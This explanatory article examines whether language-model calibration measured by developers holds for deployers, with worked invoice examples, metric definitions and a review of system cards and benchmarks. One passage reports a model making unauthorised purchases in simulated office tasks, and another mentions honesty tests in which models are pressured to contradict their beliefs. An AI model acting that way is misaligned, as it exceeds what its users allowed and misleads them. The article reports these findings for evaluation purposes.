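# Does a language model's calibration, as measured by its developer, hold in deployment?

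## What calibration is, and who stands between the model and its user

Calibration is how closely the confidence of predictions matches how often they are right. A language model, an AI system that answers text with text, is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence, and so on. Developers, the organisations that train and release such models, can measure calibration before release, using questions and instructions they choose. Whoever later deploys the model has different questions and writes different instructions, so the developer's measurement may not hold for their use.

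This matters in practice once software acts on the model's confidence. Suppose a company uses a language model to read supplier invoices. Amounts and account numbers with a confidence above 90% go straight into the books, and a clerk checks the rest. Large vendors describe such arrangements in their own guidance. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide for programmers who use Google's Gemini models, shows how to accept a classification only if the model's confidence exceeds "a certain level, like 90%". Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, which covers a service that extracts fields from documents, says that a prediction with a confidence of 0.95 is likely correct 19 times out of 20, and suggests using the score to choose between automatic acceptance and human review.

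The company needs to know whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If they are, at most about one in ten of the unchecked entries is wrong. If they are right only 80% of the time, about twice as many errors reach the books, and those errors look exactly like correct entries.

### Where a confidence score comes from

A confidence score is any number that expresses how likely an answer is to be right. Language models produce these scores in three main ways.

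A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Token confidence is calculated from these probabilities, which commercial interfaces often supply as natural logarithms, or logprobs. In Dong's example, a model labeling a hesitant remark about a restaurant gives "Neutral" a logprob of −0.0214. Raising e to that power gives a probability of 97.9%, compared with 0.8% for "Positive" and 0.4% for "Negative". The score for an answer of several tokens is the product of their probabilities, so long answers get low scores merely for being long. A common remedy is to use the geometric mean instead. An answer of four tokens, each with probability 0.9, scores 0.66 as a product and 0.9 as a geometric mean.

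The 97.9% measures how strongly the model favours the word "Neutral" as the next piece of that text. None of these numbers is yet a probability of being right. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, point out that the usual calibration error treats a score as a probability of correctness, which a token score need not be. Measurement is needed to find out whether a token score can be used that way.

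Verbalized confidence is simpler to obtain because the model writes it when prompted, as a number or in words such as "I am 80% sure". Kim and Kang prompt the model for only a best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 that the guess is correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that one can ask for such a number on almost any task, but that it mixes the model's access to usable information about its own uncertainty with its ability to put that information accurately into words.

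A consistency score measures how often a model gives the same answer when a program asks it the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling. Seven matching answers out of ten give a score of 0.7. The method needs neither logprobs nor a stated confidence. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) gives the intuition that a confident model should give stable answers, but adds that consistency does not guarantee correctness. A model can repeat the same mistake in every sample. The score is also coarse when samples are few, a limitation that *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) mentions. With five samples, it moves in steps of 0.2.

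People also read hedges and refusals as signs of doubt, but someone has to translate these into numbers before they can go into the formulas below.

### ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

Each measure needs a confidence score for every answer and a verdict on whether the answer was right (1) or wrong (0). An invoice total is easy to mark right or wrong, but a free-text summary of a contract is not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense treat how to define both the score and the verdict for such text as an open research problem.

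Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard formal definition. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p.

If a model is calibrated, we should expect 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 to be correct. Calibration describes the predictions as a group, so it doesn't identify which ones are wrong.

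In practice few answers share exactly the same confidence, so analysts sort them into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. Kim and Kang, for instance, use ten bins of equal width. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by their size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, accₘ is the share of correct answers in the bin, and confₘ is the bin's mean confidence. The best possible value is zero.

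The Brier score does without bins. Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, and it is the mean squared difference between confidence pᵢ and outcome yᵢ:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, derives the expected score for a single prediction. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model's confidence in it is p, the expected score is p² − 2pq + q, which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only (p − q)² depends on p, so the expected score is lowest when p equals q and at no other value, which is why statisticians call the Brier score strictly proper. The remainder, q(1 − q), applies even to a perfect forecaster and is largest, at 0.25, when an answer is as likely to be right as wrong.

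AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination: how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence; AUROC is the share of such bets one would win. With ties counting one half, as in Kim and Kang's definition,

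AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ × P(s⁺ = s⁻)

where s⁺ is the score of a randomly drawn right answer and s⁻ that of a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

### One hundred invoices

Let the model read 100 invoice totals and get 70 right, with a score that takes only two values.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
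|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.6 | 0 |

Half the answers have a gap of 0.1 and half have none, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

For the Brier score, each of the 40 right answers at 0.9 adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the total, and each of the 10 wrong ones adds 0.9² = 0.81. At 0.6, each of the 30 right answers adds 0.4² = 0.16, and each of the 20 wrong ones adds 0.6² = 0.36. The total is 0.4 + 8.1 + 4.8 + 7.2 = 20.5, and dividing by the 100 answers gives 0.205.

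AUROC compares each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 40 × 20 = 800 of them. The scores tie in 40 × 10 + 30 × 20 = 1,000 pairs, and each tie counts as half, which adds 500. AUROC is therefore 1,300 / 2,100, or about 0.62.

If we replace this score with a constant 0.7 for all 100 answers, confidence equals accuracy and ECE is exactly 0. The Brier score is (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.210. Every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. The constant score is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to check. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to estimate their confidence, warns that a model that predicts its average accuracy for every example can look well calibrated without giving any information about which answers are likely to be wrong.

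| Score | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 or 0.6 (the 0.9s relabelled) | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |

If the company accepts every entry scored 0.9, it expects 5 wrong entries among 50 but gets 10. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) defines the overconfidence rate as the share of wrong answers among those above a chosen confidence threshold. With the threshold just below 0.9, the rate here is 20%. An ECE of 0.05 is little indication of this, because half the answers in the average are scored 0.6, and the company would never have accepted those unchecked. ECE over all answers can be small even when the gap between confidence and accuracy is large for the scores the deployer relies on.

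The score still helps the clerk find errors. If the clerk checks the 50 answers scored 0.6, they find 20 of the 30 errors. With the constant score, they could only pick 50 invoices at random and would find 15 errors on average.

The Brier scores in the table look odd at first, since the miscalibrated score beats the perfectly calibrated constant. The reason is that the Brier score depends on discrimination as well as calibration. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) applies to language models a decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973:

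Brier = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For the 0.9-or-0.6 score, miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210 = 0.205. For the constant, miscalibration and resolution are both zero, so the total is 0.210.

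The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores hard to compare between sets of questions, as Hoessly warns. If a model gets 90% of the questions right, giving every answer a confidence of 0.9 yields a Brier score of 0.09. That is far lower than 0.205, even though identical confidences give no information about which answers are wrong.

Researchers disagree about which of these measures deserves most weight. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether the scores match actual accuracy. Halving every score in the example leaves AUROC at 0.62 but raises ECE to 0.325. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* relies on AUROC because stated confidence and agreement counts often rank answers sensibly even when their scale is off. For the invoice company, weak discrimination is harder to fix than poor calibration.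 Relabelling the 0.9s as 0.8 brings ECE to zero, as the last row of the table shows, whereas no relabelling of a constant score can separate good entries from bad ones. The company still needs a calibration measure, because a ranking alone is not enough to decide where to set its threshold.

### Overconfidence, underconfidence and the reliability diagram

A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident when the reverse is true. ECE does not distinguish the two, because it takes the absolute value of each gap. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) therefore also report mean confidence minus accuracy, which keeps the sign. For the 0.9-or-0.6 score, this is 0.75 − 0.70 = 0.05, a mild overconfidence.

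Opposite errors can cancel in the signed figure. If 80% of the answers at 0.9 were right and 70% of those at 0.6, mean confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75 and the difference would be zero, even though every score was off by 0.1. ECE would be 0.10, but it would also fall to zero if the analyst used one bin for everything from 0.5 to 1, so an ECE figure is incomplete without its bins.

A reliability diagram shows the same information bin by bin instead of as an average. The horizontal axis is confidence, the vertical axis is accuracy, and each bin is a point. If the model is perfectly calibrated, all points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. In the invoice example, the point for 0.6 lies on the diagonal, and the point for 0.9 lies below it, at an accuracy of 0.8. The company would look at the right-hand end first,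 because it accepts those answers unchecked.

Guo and colleagues note that a reliability diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large dip may reflect only a few cases. The diagram's shape can also change with the choice of bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) proposes an automatic way of grouping answers to address this instability. The diagram shows only calibration, so the constant score would appear as one point at 0.7, exactly on the diagonal, and discrimination has to be measured separately.

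### From developer to user

The invoice company probably did not get its model directly from the developer. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides the supply chain into developers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. Developers build the general model. Fine-tuners train it further on new examples for a narrower purpose, as when a start-up adapts an open model for legal advice. Integrators build it into a product, as when a software firm adds a model to a recruitment system. Deployers use the product in their work, as when a hospital uses a diagnostic tool. One large technology company can hold several of these roles at once.

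Under the EU AI Act's definitions, as given in the European Commission's *Article 3* in May 2026, a developer that puts a model on the market is a "provider", and a vendor that integrates a model into its own system is a "downstream provider". A "deployer" is any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except when the use is personal and non-professional.

Box, which sells document storage, is an example of a vendor between a model's developer and its deployer. Its software uses Google's Gemini models to extract fields from customers' documents and attaches a confidence score to each extraction. Here Google is the developer and Box's customer is the deployer. Box's documentation suggests that customers approve high-confidence extractions automatically and send the others to a person. The user, perhaps a clerk who pays the invoice, may see only the approved entry and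 not its score. Box also advises customers to track how often high-confidence extractions are correct and to adjust their thresholds accordingly. This leaves the measuring to the deployer, who does not always have the access it requires.

Several things can change between the developer's measurement and that entry in the books, and the questions change almost by definition. Guo and colleagues define calibration using the probability of being right over a particular distribution of questions and correct answers, so a calibration figure describes a model on a particular set of questions. If the model with the constant score of 0.7 reads only half of a batch of badly scanned invoices correctly, its ECE goes from 0 to 0.20, although neither the model nor the score has changed. A different mix of questions can also raise ECE, even if the accuracy at each confidence level stays as in the table.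 If 80 of the 100 answers now come with a confidence of 0.9, ECE rises from 0.05 to 0.08.

A fine-tuner changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, which changes the probabilities behind every answer. Vendors and deployers change the prompt. Most put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message. A token's probability depends on all the text before it, so the same answer to the same question can get a different score under a different system prompt. Kim and Kang therefore advise checking confidence scores under the prompt in actual use. The developer may also replace the model with a newer one. The company's invoices, prompt and 90% threshold may all stay the same, but any calibration figure it relied on was measured on the old model.

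## What published calibration figures cover

A calibration figure describes a model under one measurement protocol: the version of the model the developer tested, the questions, the prompt, the number used as the confidence score, the method for deciding whether an answer was right, and the formula that turned the results into a figure. A deployer needs to know the protocol to use the figure. Different protocols can produce different figures for the same model without any of them being wrong.

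A calibration figure can quickly go out of date simply because the developer releases new versions of the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the documents that describe Google's models, lists cards for four successive versions of Gemini Flash, dated between 19 May and 2 September 2026. A calibration figure for the May version would have been three versions behind by early September. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the last of the four cards, describes the model as based on its predecessor, 3.7 Flash. The two may still differ in calibration, because further training can change it considerably, as OpenAI found with GPT-4.

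### GPT-4's multiple-choice plots

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains two reliability diagrams for GPT-4, one after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and one after post-training, which includes further training on human feedback. The questions are a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The score is token confidence, the probability that the model gives to each of the letters A, B, C and D. OpenAI calls the pre-trained model "highly calibrated" and reports that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

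Commercial chat models are post-trained, so the favourable plot describes a model that few deployers use. Deployers could not have detected the difference in calibration from accuracy, because the versions before and after post-training did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams in the same report.

The plots are also unusual in that OpenAI binned the model's confidence in all four options, including the three it did not choose. Suppose a model always gives 0.9 to the option it chooses and splits the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three, and that its choice is right 80% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 for the chosen option. Each of the other options has a confidence of 0.033 and is right 6.7% of the time on average, a gap of 0.033. ECE is therefore 0.05 over all four options but 0.1 over the chosen options alone, and a deployer who acts only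 on the chosen option needs the second figure.

The GPT-4 plots are even less informative about free-text answers. In MMLU, each answer is a single-token letter, and one of the four options is always right. An invoice total can be written as "1,200", "1200.00" or "GBP 1,200", and the model divides its probability among these spellings even if it gives almost none to any other amount. The total may also be missing from the page. These differences don't make the plots wrong, but the invoice company can't use even the post-trained plot to determine how often an extracted total with a token confidence of 0.9 is correct.

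OpenAI also doesn't describe the prompt in the caption to its calibration plots, so an outsider who wanted to repeat the measurement would have to guess it. OpenAI put five worked examples in the prompt for its headline MMLU accuracy, but may not have done the same for the plots.

### Hallucination and abstention rates in newer system cards

Developers now publish system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model and what they found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, removed identifying details, and had the new model respond. The card reports how often the new responses contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged error. Neither rate measures calibration, because neither involves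 a confidence score.

OpenAI warns that these rates should be much higher than in normal use, because it chose conversations that are prone to error. The selection may also favour the new model in comparisons, because OpenAI chose conversations where an older model got something wrong, whether or not the new model would.

Astra's launch announcement gave a separate headline figure, a hallucination rate, which changed twice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, tracked it through archived copies of the page. It was 4.2% at first, 2% about three hours later, and 4.2% again by the next evening. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint (a saved state of the model), the scaffold (the software around it) and the test run. A variation of that size is as large as the figure itself. Two Stanford researchers,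 Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card does not give the number of test items for this benchmark. Without that number, readers cannot calculate the margin of error. With 500 items, chance alone would put a 95% interval of roughly 2.4% to 6.0% around a rate of 4.2%. With 5,000 items, the interval would be 3.6% to 4.8%.

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a detailed review of the system card, describes several honesty tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On MASK, which puts a model under pressure to contradict its own beliefs, the model avoided doing so 85% of the time. On AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that penalises wrong answers and lets a model decline to answer, it declined only 2% of the time, which the review attributes to overconfidence. These results are more relevant to calibration than OpenAI's error rates, since a model that declines is in effect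 reporting doubt, but they don't compare stated confidence with accuracy.

A deployer of Gemini 4 Argon can search two documents for calibration figures: a model card updated on 13 October 2026 and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report's early chapters cover safeguards and misuse, including chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Abstention rates carry information that accuracy does not. The Decoder gives an example from the part of FACTS, a factual accuracy benchmark, that tests what models know without looking anything up. GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and got 64.3% of the rest right. OpenAI's o3 declined 1.9% and got 58.2% of the rest right. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 gave about 56 right answers and 31 wrong ones, while o3 gave about 57 right and 41 wrong. GPT-5 therefore gave about ten fewer wrong answers than o3, and about one fewer right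 answer.

Two models can have the same abstention rate but very different calibration. Suppose each gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10. One attaches a confidence of 0.67 to every answer it gives, and the other attaches 0.95. The first is almost perfectly calibrated, since 60 of its 90 answers are right, while the second is overconfident by 28 points. An abstention rate reflects only a model's single cutoff between answering and declining, so it doesn't show how accurate the model is above the invoice company's 90% confidence cutoff.

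A model that hardly ever declines to answer may still be well calibrated, since it might mark its guesses as guesses. But AA-Omniscience penalises wrong guesses, so answering nearly everything would be a poor strategy there. This makes the review's charge of overconfidence plausible for Fable 5.1, though only confidence scores could confirm or refute it.

Rankings on AA-Omniscience also depend heavily on which metric is used. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the earlier Claude Fable 5, reports that the model came first on factual accuracy and on the combined index, which balances recall against invention. It came only 15th on the non-hallucination rate, which reflects how often a model declines or admits ignorance instead of answering wrongly. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, reports that in spring 2026 the leaders on the index, accuracy and hallucination rate were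 models from three different developers. The leader also varied by subject, and the company advises choosing a model based on its intended use.

### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the large developers, tests stated confidence directly. The researchers gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and asked each model every question three times, for about 9,000 queries in all. They asked for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained in the prompt that 100 means certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options.

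The lead author wrote the questions by hand and keeps them private so that they do not end up in training data. The set has 50 questions of each of four kinds: spatial puzzles, calculations in which a small slip gives a plausible wrong answer, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

The main measure is the Brier score. The table gives the results for six of the models. Its last column shows the Brier score each model would get if it gave every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy, like the 0.7 in the invoice example.

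| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier with a constant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

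ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated, and give that place to Claude Opus 4.6. On the Brier score this is thin evidence. The two models tie at 0.103, and Opus comes first only before rounding, although the scores vary by 0.006 to 0.012 between runs. By ECE the best-calibrated model is GPT-5 Standard, by an equally small margin.

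Other results support the conclusion better. A smoothed version of ECE, calculated without bins, is 0.059 for Opus and 0.115 for Gemini. The last column of the table also supports the conclusion. Gemini has an initial advantage because it gets more questions right, but its confidence scores improve on a constant by only 0.040, compared with 0.079 for Opus. A company that wants to sort answers into safe and doubtful would learn more from Opus's confidence scores, although Gemini makes fewer mistakes overall.

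Five of the 15 models also did worse than what ffrench-Constant and colleagues call the calibrated-random baseline, a Brier score of 0.1875, which is what a guesser would get by picking one of four options at random and always stating 25% confidence. This baseline is harder to beat than it looks, because the guesser is wrong three times out of four but states a confidence that matches its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, slightly worse than the baseline, yet its confidence scores are more useful than a constant set at its own accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both the baseline and a constant set at its own accuracy. It had an accuracy of 55% and an average gap of 34 points between confidence and accuracy, and it was severely overconfident on spatial and word questions. It was one of Google's newer models at the time, but did worse than both of the Gemini 2.5 models in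 the test.

Calibration also varied with the kind of question. On the unknowable facts, the stronger models tended to be underconfident, stating 25% confidence but guessing right far more often than that. The benchmark's averages are taken over equal numbers of four kinds of question, which is unlikely to match the mix of questions in any deployment.

How a study scores refusals also affects the result. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replace an unusable response with a random answer at 25% confidence, so that a model cannot improve its score by refusing hard questions. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, mostly on the questions about words in books, and most of those refusals were about copyright. The rule scores such a refusal as if the model had guessed and said so, but the refusal isn't evidence of what the model knew. An abstention rate would have the same problem.

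ConfidenceBench is fairly well documented, with its prompt, scoring rules and run-to-run variation all published. But the test is quite different from the invoice company's task. The company's questions are not multiple choice, and its confidence score may come from token probabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released successors to the models tested.

### The configuration tested and the one sold

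A published figure can describe a configuration that customers do not get, even if it names the right model. The configuration includes reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. GPT-5 Standard and GPT-5 Low in the table are the same model at different settings, and the lower setting raises the Brier score from 0.117 to 0.141. OpenAI states that the scores in its Astra announcement are the maximum at any effort. Forlini reports that the page at one point listed an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 11.5% on a cybersecurity test instead of 5.5%. OpenAI explained that the higher score came from a reasoning level that it does not sell for that model.

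The software around a model can matter more than the setting. Forlini also reports that the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, scored Astra at 99.9% with a powerful set of tools and 63% with the benchmark's standard set. These figures measure accuracy rather than calibration, but a model whose accuracy changes that much needs very different confidence scores to stay calibrated.

Developers often test a model without parts of the product to see how the model behaves on its own. OpenAI ran many of Astra's safety tests without its production safeguards, and its deception tests without the standard developer prompt that OpenAI's own products include. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the results can be far from what users see. In simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 18.8% of cases. When OpenAI added the product's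 default instructions on asking for confirmation, the rate fell to 8.0%. The same instructions made little difference for Astra, where the two rates were 3.4% and 3.0%, so a deployer cannot apply a standard correction from one model to the next.

A user of Anthropic's Fable may get an answer from a different model. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, but Fable has classifiers that check for dangerous requests and can redirect them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic announced Fable 5, it had assessed alignment on Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable's would be similar. The two names are easy to confuse. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair shows that the company changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections two days after publication.

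Calibration measured on Mythos applies to Fable only for requests that reach the model the two share. Requests about invoices will rarely trigger a filter for cyberattacks, but a security firm's questions might do so often. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that the safeguards make Fable 5.1 perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. Suppose that 30% of the firm's requests go to Opus 4.8, and that among answers given with 90% confidence, the shared model is right 90% of the time and Opus 4.8 is right 75% of the time. The firm would then find 85.5% of those answers right, even if the developer's figure for the shared model were exact. To trace the shortfall, the firm would have to record which model gave each answer.

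## Choosing a confidence score and fixing how it is read

A published calibration figure applies only to the kind of confidence score it was measured on. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. If the invoice company measures stated confidence on its own documents and gets a different result from a developer's figure for token probabilities, it can't tell whether the invoices or the change of score caused the difference. The company first has to choose one score and keep reading it the same way.

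### Three scores and how they fail

| Score | What it needs | Extra cost per answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | Logprobs from the provider | None | Almost the same high value for every answer |
| Verbalized confidence | A prompt that asks for it | A few tokens | A handful of round, high values |
| Consistency score | Repeated samples and a rule for matching them | A full answer per extra sample | The same mistake in every sample |

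Token confidence is free wherever the provider supplies logprobs, but several providers no longer do. Post-training can also ruin it. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested open models from five developers on multiple-choice questions. Many of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it was correct. A model that gives 0.99 to every invoice total doesn't help the company choose which entries to check, just as the constant 0.7 didn't. Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception. Among models that reason before they answer, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probability spread over several options, while gpt-oss and Magistral did not. A histogram of a few hundred scores should show the company whether its own model's scores vary or are nearly all the same.

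Reasoning causes a further problem, because a model has often settled on an answer in its reasoning text before it writes the answer, and the answer's token probability may mostly reflect that decision. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using the same weights, and fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals. In the model with 8 billion parameters, higher token confidence raised the predicted chance of a correct answer with reasoning off (a coefficient of +0.129) and lowered it with reasoning on (−0.176). The sign did not flip in the 32-billion model, and each coefficient depends on the other five signals, so this is weak evidence that token confidence is misleading on its own. It is still a good reason to measure with the same reasoning setting as the deployment.

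Verbalized confidence works with any model that follows instructions, but models tend to give the same few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on questions of knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values covered 78% to 92% of its answers. GPT-5.2 stated 95 on 42% of the questions and was right on 85% of those. The invoice company could not use such a score to separate the safer half of the answers marked 95 from the rest.

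Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and answered 79% of those correctly, barely above its 78% accuracy on all questions. If the questions are pooled, these figures imply an AUROC below 0.6, but Dai and Wang report 0.79, so at least one of the Gemini figures needs checking.

All the models separated right from wrong answers somewhat better on a coarser scale, from 0 to 20. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found that Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values on one classification dataset, and that it stated exactly 95% more than half the time. They instead average the values a model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. If a model is 60% likely to write 95 and 40% likely to write 85, the weighted confidence is 91. This takes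 no extra inference compute, but it again requires logprobs.

Müller and colleagues' main experiment covered 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions, with ten samples per prompt. Consistency scores, which measure agreement among the final answers, did best. They tracked accuracy closely, while stated confidence and token-based scores mostly did not. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, which have had only pre-training, are remarkably well calibrated if one samples several answers and groups them by meaning.

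Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one. Grouping the answers also takes work, since "1,200" and "GBP 1,200.00" have to count as the same total. For free text, *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to group the answers, and that model's mistakes then affect the score.

Wang and colleagues also show that the usual method overstates confidence on average, because it picks the most frequent answer and takes that answer's share of the same samples as the confidence. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two totals. In five samples, one total must appear at least three times, and the more frequent total's share averages 0.69, although the model gives each total only half the time. Choosing the answer from one batch of samples and measuring its frequency in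 another corrects this. Wang and colleagues found that this method had lower calibration error than verbalized confidence for most combinations of five commercial models and three benchmarks.

More samples don't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. A model that mistakes the net amount on an invoice for the total may well do so in all ten samples and get a confidence score of 1.0. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counts an error as self-consistent only if fifteen random samples all match the wrong answer that the model gives without randomness.

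How common this is depends on the model and the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses data from a graduate course in which 53 participants drew 50 samples per question from models of the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The majority answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so high agreement barely reduced the risk of error. The course kept no record of the exact model versions, but Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a known version and got the same ECE, 0.41. In a small check of Claude models, answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 36% of the time for Opus 4.7 and 20% for Sonnet 4.6.

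Müller and colleagues also used GPQA, and the two studies seem to conflict, but their protocols differ. Müller and colleagues had the models reason at length about each option separately and judge it true or false, whereas GPT-4.1 had to choose among four letters with no instruction to reason. When participants told the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step, its ECE fell from 0.30 to 0.22. Althoubi found that reasoning also has a drawback, because it makes a model's wrong answers more alike. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers match rose from 38% to 51%. The model also made far fewer errors, so the net effect on majority voting was small.

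For invoice totals, a consistency score is a reasonable first choice if the company can afford the samples, because it is easy to check whether two amounts match. The company should check early how often unanimous answers are wrong. It may not need a fixed number of samples. In a simulation on the course data, Ding stopped sampling once a consensus had formed, which reduced the number of samples from 50 to about 20 without increasing errors.

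### The same answer after different text

Token confidence can still give very different figures for the same answers, depending on how it is read. Kim and Kang tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, giving 20 settings of 734 to 1,155 questions each. Each model answered every question once and stated its confidence. The researchers then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when reading its token probabilities.

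| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question, then "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question, then "Answer:" in the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The text before the answer changes how the model is likely to begin its reply. After a bare question about the capital of France, a chat model might well begin with "The capital of France is", so "Paris" gets a low probability as the first word, even if the model is certain to reach it. An instruction to reply with the shortest possible guess removes most of those other openings. The table fits this explanation, since the score jumps when the instruction is added and hardly changes when "Answer:" is moved. The prompt that produced the answer also gives that answer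 a higher score. Under that prompt, it scored 0.187 higher on average than the answer the same model gave under the short-guess instruction. After the bare question, the two scored almost the same.

When token confidence was read after the bare question, its ECE differed from that of verbalized confidence by 0.304 on average. Reading it in the prompt that produced the answer changed this gap by 0.287 on average and reversed which score was better calibrated in 8 of the 20 settings.

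The average ECE of token confidence was almost the same after the bare question (0.309) as in the original prompt (0.308), although the scores were mostly too low in one case and too high in the other. If a model is right 70% of the time, a mean confidence of 0.73 is much closer to its accuracy than 0.15 is, but 0.15 is closer if the model is right 30% of the time. A measurer could therefore prefer either reading, depending on how hard the questions are.

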